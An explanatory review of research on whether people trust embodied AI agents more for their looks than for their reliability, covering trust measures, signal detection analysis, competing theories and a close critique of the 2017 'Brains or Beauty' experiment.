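# Attractiveness, reliability and over-trust: what makes people trust embodied AI agents

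## What trust, reliance and over-trust mean and how they are measured

An embodied agent is software or a machine that has a face, a body or a voice. Examples include humanoid robots, animated assistants on websites and chatbots with a portrait. Smart speakers are a less obvious example, but Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) argue in *Talking body* for including them, because complex speech has so far come only from humans and so suggests a human presence by itself.

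People ask these agents for answers and recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. Users therefore have to decide whether to accept each one, usually without seeing how the system works and often without knowing the subject well. How the agent looks and sounds may then sway the decision. In an experiment published in 2017, users' trust in an agent was at least as closely related to its attractiveness, meaning how good-looking they found it, as to its accuracy.

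In the second experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), about 800 people answered questions with or without access to incorrect AI advice. Access to this advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. It also made people decline to judge less often, by about 16 points, and raised their confidence by about 46 points on a 100-point scale. Higher stakes reduced the increase in confidence by about 10 points but made no clear difference to the loss of accuracy.

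### Attitude and behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion, handing over money or following a robot. The intention to rely comes between the two, and trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change reliance without changing trust.

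A second widely used definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for trust within organisations, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still distinguishes trust from reliance in this way, treating trust as the willingness and reliance as acting on the advice. Under either definition, trust and reliance can differ. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI systems less than human experts but relied on the AI systems more, partly because of social barriers between them and the experts.

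Reliability is the share of an agent's suggestions or actions that are correct. Over-trust means trusting or relying on an agent more than its reliability warrants. The most direct evidence of it is a user accepting wrong suggestions. Under-trust means ignoring an agent that would have helped. Lee and See describe cases of both. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

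Calibration is how closely a user's trust or reliance matches the agent's actual reliability. It can be judged overall, by whether the user accepts about as many answers as the agent gets right, and case by case, by whether the user accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Engagement is how much people choose to use an agent, by asking its advice, returning to it or spending time with it. It differs from reliance, because a person can consult an agent every day and still overrule it every time.

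### Questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covered 23 studies. Thirteen used only a survey, and three more combined a survey with interviews or focus groups. Only seven defined trust.

The most common instrument is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, now known as the Trust in Automation Scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) prints all twelve of its statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable: the system is dependable, is reliable, has integrity and provides security, and the rater is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it. Five are unfavourable: the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded manner and will have a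 harmful outcome, and the rater is wary of it and suspicious of its intent, action or output. Researchers usually reverse the ratings for those five, then average all twelve.

Scores on the scale are higher when a system is described as reliable. McGrath and colleagues had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app, each of which had worked either well or badly. The virtual assistant scored 5.03 on average with a good record and 3.38 with a bad one, and the gaps for the other two were similar. A statistical model that included the trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to use the system. But participants only reported their intentions in a questionnaire, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

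There is also a dispute over what the twelve ratings add up to. Jian and colleagues took trust and distrust to be opposite ends of one line. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that idea with 1,485 people, and their data pointed to two separate factors, as did those of McGrath and colleagues. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) therefore objects to reversing the distrust items and adding them in. With embodied agents the objection has some bite: a friendly face might raise confidence and leave wariness untouched, and a single average would blur the two. (Another split, between affective trust, which rests on feelings about the agent, and cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of its competence, cuts across this one.)

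Researchers also disagree about whether people trust agents as they trust other people or as they trust machines. Those who think that people treat talking machines socially tend to use scales for trust in people, which ask about competence, benevolence and integrity. Others think that people expect different things from machines, and ask about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, find that ability applies well to machines, but integrity and benevolence apply less well. An autopilot, for example, has no motives that a pilot could share. Lee and See had already adapted the three concepts to automation as performance (how well it works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do).

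Haresamudram and colleagues gave both kinds of scale to the same 800 people, who each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto planning a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices, from basic text-to-speech to a real human recording. The two kinds of trust score did not differ significantly in any of the eight groups. The researchers set aside one voice, a human recording that they had distorted until many listeners disliked it. Among the other three voices, neither body nor voice affected either score, although both affected how human-like people found the agent. These results give some support for comparing studies that used different scales, but the participants only watched the agent succeed and had nothing at stake. The two scores might well differ after an agent fails, since a user could still think it well-meaning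 but no longer think it reliable.

None of these instruments can show over-trust on its own. A score of 6 out of 7 may be far too high for an agent that is right 60% of the time and about fair for one that is right 99% of the time. The score does not convert into a percentage of correct answers, and it does not record which answers the user accepted. Perceived accuracy is easier to compare with actual accuracy, because users estimate the percentage of the agent's answers that were right and researchers can subtract the actual percentage. However, a user who correctly estimates 80% may still not know which answers to reject.

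In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Within each explanation condition, however, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two of them and a statistically insignificant −0.17 in the third. Pooling groups with different averages can produce a trend that no single group shows, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that trust scores can be used to measure reliance.

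### Measures of behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of the agent's suggestions that a user accepts. Another is how often the user changes a first answer after seeing the agent's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far the user moves from a first guess towards the agent's estimate. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the agent and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. These are weak measures of over-trust because they don't take into account whether the agent was right.

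*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that did take correctness into account. Thirteen of them measured over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. A user who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer without the advice. To separate these cases, 20 of the studies had people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. This design yields two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the agent's answer when they were initially wrong and the agent was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their own answer when they were initially right and the agent was wrong.

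Trust can also be measured with a trust game, in which a player receives money and decides how much to pass to an opponent. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, and the opponent may return some or none of it. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) gave 1,077 Americans a hypothetical $1,000 and an opponent described as a robot, described as an artificial intelligence, or identified only by name. The robot and AI labels made no difference to the amounts passed. These amounts can be compared between groups, but they could not show over-trust in this study because the opponent never acted and so had no reliability to compare them with. The game also measures trust in the opponent's generosity rather than in the correctness of its answers.

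Researchers can also record how much people check what an AI tells them. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Little checking may therefore indicate high trust, but people may just as easily check little because they are bored or already know the answer.

### One agent, two users

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. User A accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Measured by total acceptances, A relies on the agent more, with 92 against B's 76. A accepts slightly more of the right answers than B, but far more of the wrong ones (80% against 20%).

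Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates two things that these figures mix together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used it to think about how people spot faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed them in applying it to the acceptance of advice. The idea is that every answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a better impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the user accepts whatever clears a certain bar. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

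d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The discrimination score d′ is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers leave, so a user with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart. The criterion c is the user's threshold for accepting an answer. It is negative when the user is generally ready to accept answers and positive when the user is generally reluctant to.

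| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 76/80 = 0.95 | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.80 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.24 | −0.22 |

User A accepts answers much more readily than user B and is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a good decision means accepting a right answer or refusing a wrong one, A makes 80 good decisions, the same number as someone who accepted all 100 answers unread, while B makes 88. Overall calibration would not have been enough either, because a user who accepted 80 answers at random would match the agent's reliability perfectly but have a d′ of zero and make about 68 good decisions.

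The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread, which researchers cannot test with a simple accept-or-refuse task. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also gives an infinite z, and such rates occur easily when the agent makes few errors during an experiment. A common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers before computing each rate.

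Suppose the agent is given a pleasant face that makes B as ready to accept answers as A but doesn't change B's discrimination. With d′ still at 2.12 and c at −1.24, B accepts about 79 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones. B still makes about 88 good decisions, because accepting seven more right answers offsets accepting seven more wrong ones. But B accepts nearly three times as many wrong answers, which matters a great deal if a wrong answer means the wrong dose of a drug. If the agent were right only half the time, the same change would reduce B's good decisions from 85 to about 71. A feature that made the agent sound unsure when it was likely to be wrong could instead raise d′.

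People are often too reluctant to accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews, in which the AI advice came as plain labels or probabilities. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people's first answers, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, but they cover only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for A and B. In one of the datasets, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time unaided, compared with 87% for the AI, and would have done better by accepting more of its advice.

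## Why a good-looking agent might be trusted more

Researchers have proposed several ways a pleasant face might affect which of an agent's answers a user accepts, even though it doesn't help the user identify the wrong ones. Their theories mostly make the same predictions about an agent that is both good-looking and accurate, but they differ on a good-looking agent that is often wrong and on a plain one that is nearly always right.

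### The attractiveness stereotype in people

The oldest explanation comes from research on the attractiveness stereotype, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) recalled wondering whether looks affect liking partly by changing people's beliefs about things they can't see, such as personality. To find out, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972), in *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, showed people photographs of good-looking, average and homely strangers and had them rate the strangers' personalities and guess how their lives would turn out. Participants rated the good-looking strangers as having more desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of life, including work and marriage.

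The title of that paper became a slogan, but it overstates the effect. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, broke the effect down by trait. Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues (1991) combined 76 studies. Feingold (1992), in *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think*, used a narrower set of 30, with 4,727 participants. The table gives their results as effect sizes, the gap between the average ratings of attractive and unattractive people, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.88, the average attractive person scores higher than about 81% of unattractive people. With an effect of 0.31, the figure is about 62%. The numbers for Eagly and colleagues come from Khan's (2011) doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Embodied Agents within the User Interface*.

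| Trait | Eagly and colleagues | Feingold |
|---|---|---|
| Social competence or social skills | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Sexual warmth | – | 0.78 |
| Adjustment or mental health | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Potency or dominance | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Sociability | – | 0.46 |
| Intellectual competence or intelligence | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Integrity or character | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Concern for others | 0.01 | – |
| Modesty | −0.67 | −0.34 |

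Feingold's "character" covers honesty, sincerity, trustworthiness, morality and kindness. On average, then, people did not think good-looking strangers were more honest than plain ones. They did think good-looking strangers were more intelligent, but this effect was only about a third to two-thirds as large as the effect for social skill. If the stereotype carries over to artificial agents, a good-looking agent should gain trust mainly by seeming capable, and much less by seeming honest or well-meaning.

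It is unclear how well these figures apply to advice. The participants in Feingold's experiments had never met the people they judged. Feingold also left out studies in which participants judged someone as a teacher, therapist, job applicant or communicator, the situations most like taking advice. Eagly and colleagues found that the strength of the stereotype depended partly on whether participants had other information about the person, and someone who has used an agent for a week has plenty of other information about it.

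The stereotype is also mostly wrong about intelligence. In a separate analysis, Feingold found generally trivial relationships between how good-looking people were and how they scored on tests of personality and mental ability, although good-looking people did have better social skills. There is even less reason to expect a link in artificial agents, because a designer can put any face on any system. (A company that can afford a good illustrator may also be able to afford a good model, but that is a weak clue.)

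Trust may also make an agent seem more attractive. He et al. (2021) found that people consider morally better people more attractive. So users who rate an agent as both attractive and trustworthy may have come to like its looks because it served them well. Ruling this out requires an experiment in which researchers assign the agent's face.

### Do people treat machines as people?

This matters for a robot or an animated face only if people judge machines somewhat as they judge each other. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that they do. They reasoned that because only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history, the brain evolved quick, automatic responses to social cues and has not had time to evolve different ones for computers. As they put it, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic." On this view, someone can know that a computer has no feelings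 and still be polite to it. The theory is called "computers are social actors". The early evidence that Haresamudram and colleagues list in its support includes findings that people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer when the experimenters called it a teammate.

The best-known test, from 1994, was about politeness. A computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking. The students did the same with the computer, giving it an average rating of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

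But each group had only about ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Heyselaar also suggests that people may have been polite on both machines because they now assume that computers share data over the internet. Both averages match the polite ratings from 1994, which fits the second explanation, but comparing students nearly thirty years apart is risky.

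The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that the response is automatic in everyone and does not change with experience. It is weaker evidence about agents with a face, since the computer had none. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites the result but predicts that the theory will still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory, in which people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them that replace the ones they learned with people. A user might then judge a good-looking chatbot by what earlier good-looking chatbots were like. Khan's participants rated attractive agents more favourably than unattractive ones and found them more persuasive, but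 Khan also concluded that the theory needs changing, because people do not always treat agents as they treat each other.

### Feelings and evidence

If people respond to an agent's looks, the response may change their affective trust, which is based on feelings, more than their cognitive trust, which is based on evidence. Lee and See similarly divide trust in automation into three processes. In the analytic process, users reason from what they know of the system's performance. In the analogical process, they judge it by its category or reputation, as someone might trust a bank's software because it comes from a bank. In the affective process, their feelings shape their trust. A pleasant face could affect users' feelings directly, and a face that looks like a doctor's could work by analogy, but neither gives users evidence of how well the agent performs.

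Looks probably matter most when users have little else to go on. Song, Luximon and Luximon (2023), in *Facial Anthropomorphic Trustworthiness Scale for Social Robots*, argue that people faced with a complex question, and with too little or too much information, fall back on whatever is easiest to process, such as a face. Their example is voters choosing a political leader. Users who don't know a subject well enough to catch a good-looking agent's mistakes would have to go by the impression it makes, and they are also the users a wrong answer is most likely to harm.

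Trust based on feeling is harder to separate from trust based on evidence in practice. In the meta-analyses, good looks raised ratings of intelligence, which is a kind of competence. A user may therefore rate an agent as competent only because it has a nice face, and so score high on a questionnaire meant to measure cognitive trust. To find out whether the rating rests on evidence, researchers have to vary the agent's accuracy and see whether the rating changes too.

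### The uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that looking more human could hurt a robot's appeal. In his account, people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost but not quite human. At that point liking drops sharply and people find the robot eerie. Liking recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori drew this as a curve, and the dip in it is called the uncanny valley.

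One explanation of the uncanny valley is that near-human faces fall short of the standards by which people judge human beauty. If so, eerie faces are ugly faces, and the valley is an effect of attractiveness. Another is that people dislike mismatches, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face, in which case an agent with beautiful features could still repel people. The evidence for mismatches is fairly strong, but researchers dispute the curve itself. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies because earlier findings had been inconclusive.

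A 2025 review asked whether eeriness lowers trust. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, collected 53 studies, of which 41 tested the link with trust or something close to it, such as perceived competence or willingness to use the agent. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through some other factor, and ten reported no effect. (Ten studies count as both direct and conditional.)

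The agent's job was one such factor. Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly human-like robots, presented as either hotel clerks or tutors. Trust dipped partway along the range in both roles, but less for the tutors. Contact with the agent also helped. In Paetzel and Castellano (2019), 48 people felt less uncomfortable with a robot with an unsettling face once it had introduced itself, and rated it as more competent after playing a game with it. Dai and MacDorman (2021) had 441 people consult a virtual doctor. The 3D-animated versions looked the eeriest, but eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow the advice. The doctor's bedside manner did affect their intentions.

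The review offers little evidence about reliance. In 42 of the 53 studies, people only looked at pictures, watched videos or read transcripts, and 46 measured trust only by what people said. Alipour and colleagues found no study that measured trust through behaviour while people interacted with an agent. They also accepted each study's claim to have produced an uncanny valley.

### Attractive, human-like, cute or trustworthy-looking

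Attractiveness is different from human-likeness, though researchers often confuse the two. A cartoon fox may be attractive without looking human, and a photograph of a plain man is completely human-like. Cuteness is a third quality, which comes from babyish features such as large round eyes and a short nose. Facial trustworthiness is how trustworthy a face looks to strangers, regardless of how its owner behaves. People form this impression within about a tenth of a second, according to *Trust in AI Agent* (Song and Luximon, 2020), and experimenters have tested whether people will invest money based on it.

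Some features make a face look both more attractive and more trustworthy. Song and Luximon reviewed 45 articles on the faces of people, products and robots, and report that smiles and make-up have this effect. Babyish features make people look both cute and honest. Other features can affect attractiveness and trust differently. People tend to see a wide, short face as dominant and untrustworthy, yet they may like a product with a wide "face", such as the front of a car, because it suggests that the owner has status.

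Some research doesn't clearly separate attractiveness from other qualities, such as human-likeness. Alipour and colleagues cite an earlier review as showing that agents with "a more attractive and human-like appearance" can gain trust regardless of their expertise or reliability, but this leaves open which of the two qualities increased trust. The questionnaire by Song and colleagues for rating how trustworthy a robot's face looks includes human-likeness as one of its four parts, so a robot can score higher by looking more human. Nine of the 53 studies in the uncanny valley review used attractiveness, along with eeriness, to measure how people reacted to an agent, although attractiveness could equally be a cause of the reaction. An experimenter who replaces a drawing of a robot with a photograph of a smiling model changes all of these qualities at once and can't tell which one affected trust.

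### Trust as successful prediction

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, doubt that appearance matters much. They cite a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies, in which giving a system a human-like face accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust, whether the studies measured trust by ratings or by behaviour. A more realistic face improved ratings slightly but made no difference to behaviour. Two per cent is small but not negligible, since it corresponds to an effect size of about 0.29, close to Feingold's figure for looks and perceived intelligence.

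Their alternative, the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, defines trust as the user's confidence in their ability to predict when the system will make mistakes. The user expects the system to perform a certain way under the current conditions, then sees how it does. If the expectation was right, the user becomes more confident in the next one; otherwise the user loses confidence and revises the expectation. Reliability matters because it shows how often to expect errors, but not when. A user who knows only that an agent is right 90% of the time may abruptly lose trust in it after an unexpected mistake, while one who knows that it fails mainly on questions about tax law can keep trusting it on everything else.

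Looks can affect trust at first, because a new user may assume that a human-like agent has human-like abilities. Carter and colleagues expect this advantage to "quickly dissipate" as the user sees what the agent can do. In one study they cite, newcomers put more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, but the difference disappeared once they understood the robots better. A human-like feature has a lasting benefit only if it helps the user predict errors. Carter and colleagues give the example of a cartoon figure that shrugged to signal a partly self-driving car's uncertainty. People who saw it trusted the car more, and their trust matched its performance better. Carter and colleagues' own experiment, with a simulated submarine periscope, supported their model.

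The model depends on users finding out when the agent was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a filing deadline may not discover a mistake for months, if ever, and until then has no evidence of the error to weigh against the agent's looks. The model's definition of trust is also unusual, and is closer to what other researchers call calibration. An agent that is always wrong in fog would count as well trusted in fog if its user knew this, although most people would call that justified distrust.

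Evidence about people gives another reason to doubt that the effect of looks fades so fast. Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of more realistic encounters, including ones between people who knew each other, and Khan reports that good-looking people still had an advantage in almost every area they examined. But users can sometimes keep count of an agent's mistakes, which friends and colleagues rarely do with each other. Good looks could also backfire if they lead users to expect too much, because the first few errors may then reduce trust in a good-looking agent more than in a plain one.

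### What each theory predicts

Suppose that people can consult either a good-looking agent that is right 60% of the time or a plain one that is right 90% of the time. Most of the theories predict that people will trust the good-looking agent more at first, so a short experiment would not distinguish between the theories. A longer one could, especially if the researchers told some users which answers were wrong and left others to guess. Few of the theories' proponents discuss this exact case, so the table is partly inference.

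| Theory | First impressions | Later ratings | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness stereotype | The good-looking agent seems more sociable and somewhat more intelligent, but no more honest | Its advantage depends on what else users learn about it | Somewhat higher, because it seems competent |
| Computers as social actors | Users judge the agent as they would a good-looking person | The effect lasts in the original theory, but may change with experience in the revised one | About the same as from an equally good-looking human adviser |
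| Affective and cognitive trust | Users like the good-looking agent more | Liking can last while ratings of competence follow accuracy | Higher when users cannot judge the advice themselves |
| Uncanny valley | Trust falls if the agent looks almost human, even if its features are good | Unease may lessen with contact | Lower for an eerie agent, but users may also reject its right answers |
| Expectation model | Users expect more of a human-like agent | The accurate agent overtakes it as users see errors | Looks soon make no difference, unless they help users predict errors |

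## The experiment that compared attractiveness with reliability

*Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) comes close to comparing attractiveness with reliability directly. In the experiment, people answered quiz questions with help from a good-looking agent and a plainer one. Each agent was right five times out of six in one round and three times out of six in another. The researchers rejected what they had considered the cautious hypothesis, that reliability matters more than attractiveness in building trust.

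### The agents and the quiz

The researchers compared attractive agents with neutral ones because they thought designers were unlikely to create an ugly agent. They took the faces from two other research groups. Stuart Gibson and Chris Solomon at the University of Kent had made the attractive man and woman as models of beauty, using ratings of facial features by 100 people in the United Kingdom. Martin Gründl at the University of Regensburg had made the neutral pair. Hairstyles affected people's ratings in pilot tests, so the researchers put the same hair on the attractive and neutral faces. All the faces were still pictures.

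The voices came from Microsoft's text-to-speech software. The attractive female voice was higher-pitched than the neutral one, and the attractive male voice was lower-pitched, in line with research on which voices people prefer in the opposite sex. The attractive voices also rose and fell slightly, stressed some words and varied in rhythm, while the neutral ones kept an even tone. In a preliminary test, 21 people rated the attractive voices higher but also thought the neutral ones sounded more like a machine.

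Twenty people took part in the experiment itself, but the researchers excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The other 19 (11 women and 8 men) were 17 to 51 years old, and ten came from Microsoft Research. All said they were heterosexual, and the researchers showed them only agents of the opposite sex, so each participant saw one attractive face and one neutral face.

The participants answered four sets of 15 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, which were hard enough that most people would need to look up most answers. They had a search engine on a second monitor and 40 seconds for each question. They earned a point for a right answer and lost a point for a wrong one. After a wrong answer, they had to keep trying until they got it right or ran out of time, which lost them another point. The screen immediately showed whether each answer was right. Anyone who reached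 75% in at least one set won a $25 gift card.

On six questions in each set, the agent offered to help. Participants could press a button marked "Tell me the answer" to hear its suggestion without penalty, then use it, check it or ignore it. When the agent was reliable, it gave five right suggestions and one wrong one per set (83% right). When it was less reliable, it gave three of each (50% right). The researchers based these levels on a 2001 study by LeeTiernan, Czerwinski and colleagues, in which people with a good first impression of a system kept using its suggestions even after it became less reliable.

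The experiment used a "2 × 2 within-subject" design, in which every participant went through all four combinations of two levels of reliability and two of attractiveness. Comparing people with themselves removes a lot of random variation, since some people rate everything highly. The order of the combinations varied, and the researchers told participants to treat each agent as unrelated to the earlier ones.

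### Ratings and behaviour

Participants rated how much they trusted each agent and how accurate they thought it was, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also recorded what participants did. The table gives the statistical tests for each measure. F compares the difference that a factor made with the random variation in the data, and p is the chance of getting an F at least that large if the factor made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depended on the other.

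| Measure | Reliability | Attractiveness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | F = 0.548, p = .469 | F = 9.642, p = .006 | F = 0.986, p = .334 |
| Rated accuracy | F = 1.536, p = .231 | F = 18.731, p < .001 | F = 0.706, p = .412 |
| Questions on which users asked to hear the advice | F = 3.485, p = .078 | F = 3.547, p = .076 | F = 4.455, p = .049 |
| Right suggestions accepted | F = 25.352, p < .001 | F = 3.888, p = .064 | F = 4.569, p = .047 |
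| Wrong suggestions accepted | F = 65.681, p < .001 | F = 0.029, p = .867 | F = 0.073, p = .790 |
| Time on questions with suggestions | F = 13.027, p = .002 | F = 6.321, p = .022 | F = 0.073, p = .790 |
| Timeouts on questions with suggestions | F = 6.892, p = .017 | F = 1.000, p = .331 | F = 0.053, p = .821 |
| Right answers | F = 3.512, p = .077 | F = 3.337, p = .084 | F = 0.476, p = .499 |
| Wrong answers | F = 5.773, p = .027 | F = 0.585, p = .454 | F = 0.249, p = .624 |

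Participants trusted the attractive agents more and thought them more accurate. Whether an agent was right 83% or 50% of the time made no significant difference to either rating. In pairwise comparisons, participants trusted the reliable attractive agent more than both the reliable neutral agent (p = .011) and the less reliable neutral one (p = .005). They also rated both attractive agents as more accurate than the reliable neutral one, including the attractive agent that was right only half the time (p = .006).

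The behavioural results were less clear-cut. Participants accepted a larger number of correct suggestions from the reliable attractive agent than from either of the less reliable agents. They did not accept significantly more from the reliable neutral agent than from the less reliable ones, although more of its suggestions were correct. They also spent less time on questions with the reliable attractive agent than with the less reliable neutral one (p = .003), which the researchers took as a sign that participants were checking its suggestions less.

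### How the researchers explained the results

Yuksel and colleagues concluded that "attractiveness is at least as important as reliability, and perhaps more so". They make a stronger claim in the summary on Microsoft's website, where they write that a reliable agent must also be attractive if people are to interact with it.

The researchers' explanation is that participants relied on affective trust because they had only just met the agents. They cite Dowell and colleagues (2015), who found that feelings were especially important in the first twelve months of a business relationship, and that evidence of competence became more important afterwards. They also cite Lewis and Weigert (1985), who argued that people whose trust rests more on feeling than on evidence are less likely to lose that trust when evidence contradicts it. Participants who liked an agent's face may therefore have overlooked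 its mistakes. The experiment could not test this explanation, because the researchers did not measure affective and cognitive trust separately. Participants might have given the same ratings simply because they had seen too few mistakes to judge by.

The researchers advise designers to use any feature, including good looks, that makes people "trust software agents enough to engage with them". They say the purpose is to encourage interaction, not to deceive, and they worry that people will under-trust reliable agents that look plain. But in their introduction they also ask whether the attractiveness stereotype could help designers cope with a machine's deficiencies. Pursuing this second aim could cause over-trust.

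The paper lists several limitations. The task was a low-stakes quiz, and people might behave differently in more complex situations or with an agent they had used for a long time. Because the faces were still and two-dimensional, participants may have accepted them more easily than they would a moving, talking figure, which could fall into the uncanny valley.

The researchers had also changed faces and voices together. To separate the two, they later ran a small pilot in which four new participants did the same quiz and heard the agents without seeing them. None of the measures differed significantly between the agents, and the participants said they were too absorbed in the task to notice much difference between the voices. This is only weak evidence that the faces produced the original result, because with four people an average difference has to be about 1.6 standard deviations to reach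 significance, so the pilot would have missed all but a very large effect. Yuksel and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Did the attractive agents cause over-trust?

The experiment found no sign that participants accepted more wrong suggestions from the attractive agents (F = 0.029, p = .867), which would have been over-trust in the strictest sense. Attractiveness affected what people said about the agents much more clearly than how they used the agents' advice.

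Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 7 instead of estimating a percentage, so the ratings also don't show whether they overestimated the attractive agents or underestimated the neutral ones. Yuksel and colleagues mostly describe their results as a lack of trust in a reliable but plain agent.

Still, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on wrong suggestions. A reliable agent made one wrong suggestion per set and a less reliable one made three, so each participant had four chances to accept a wrong suggestion from the attractive face and four from the neutral one. The F-value is compatible with a true difference of up to about half a standard deviation in either direction, measured against how much the difference varied from person to person. An effect of that size could do real harm in a product with millions of users. Participants could also catch mistakes with the search engine,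 and they lost points if they didn't. Someone who asks an agent about a symptom while walking down the street is less likely to check.

Most of the other behavioural evidence consists of counts, which are hard to interpret because the agents differed in how many right and wrong suggestions they made. A participant who accepted every suggestion would accept five right suggestions and one wrong one from a reliable agent, and three of each from a less reliable one. The two largest F-values in the table, for the effect of reliability on suggestions accepted, could therefore arise even if participants trusted all the agents equally. Dividing the counts by the number of right or wrong suggestions offered, to get hit rates and false-alarm rates, would have avoided this problem.

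The same problem affects the finding about the reliable neutral agent. The researchers say that participants treated it like the less reliable agents, because the numbers of right suggestions they accepted did not differ significantly. But a non-significant difference is not evidence that the numbers are equal, especially in a small sample. With 19 people, a comparison of two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.68 standard deviations. Even equal numbers would not mean that participants treated the agents alike, because the reliable agent offered more right suggestions. Someone who accepted three from each agent would have accepted 60% of the reliable agent's right suggestions and 100% of a less reliable agent's. That would support the view that people under-used the reliable neutral agent, but the experiment is too small to establish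 it.

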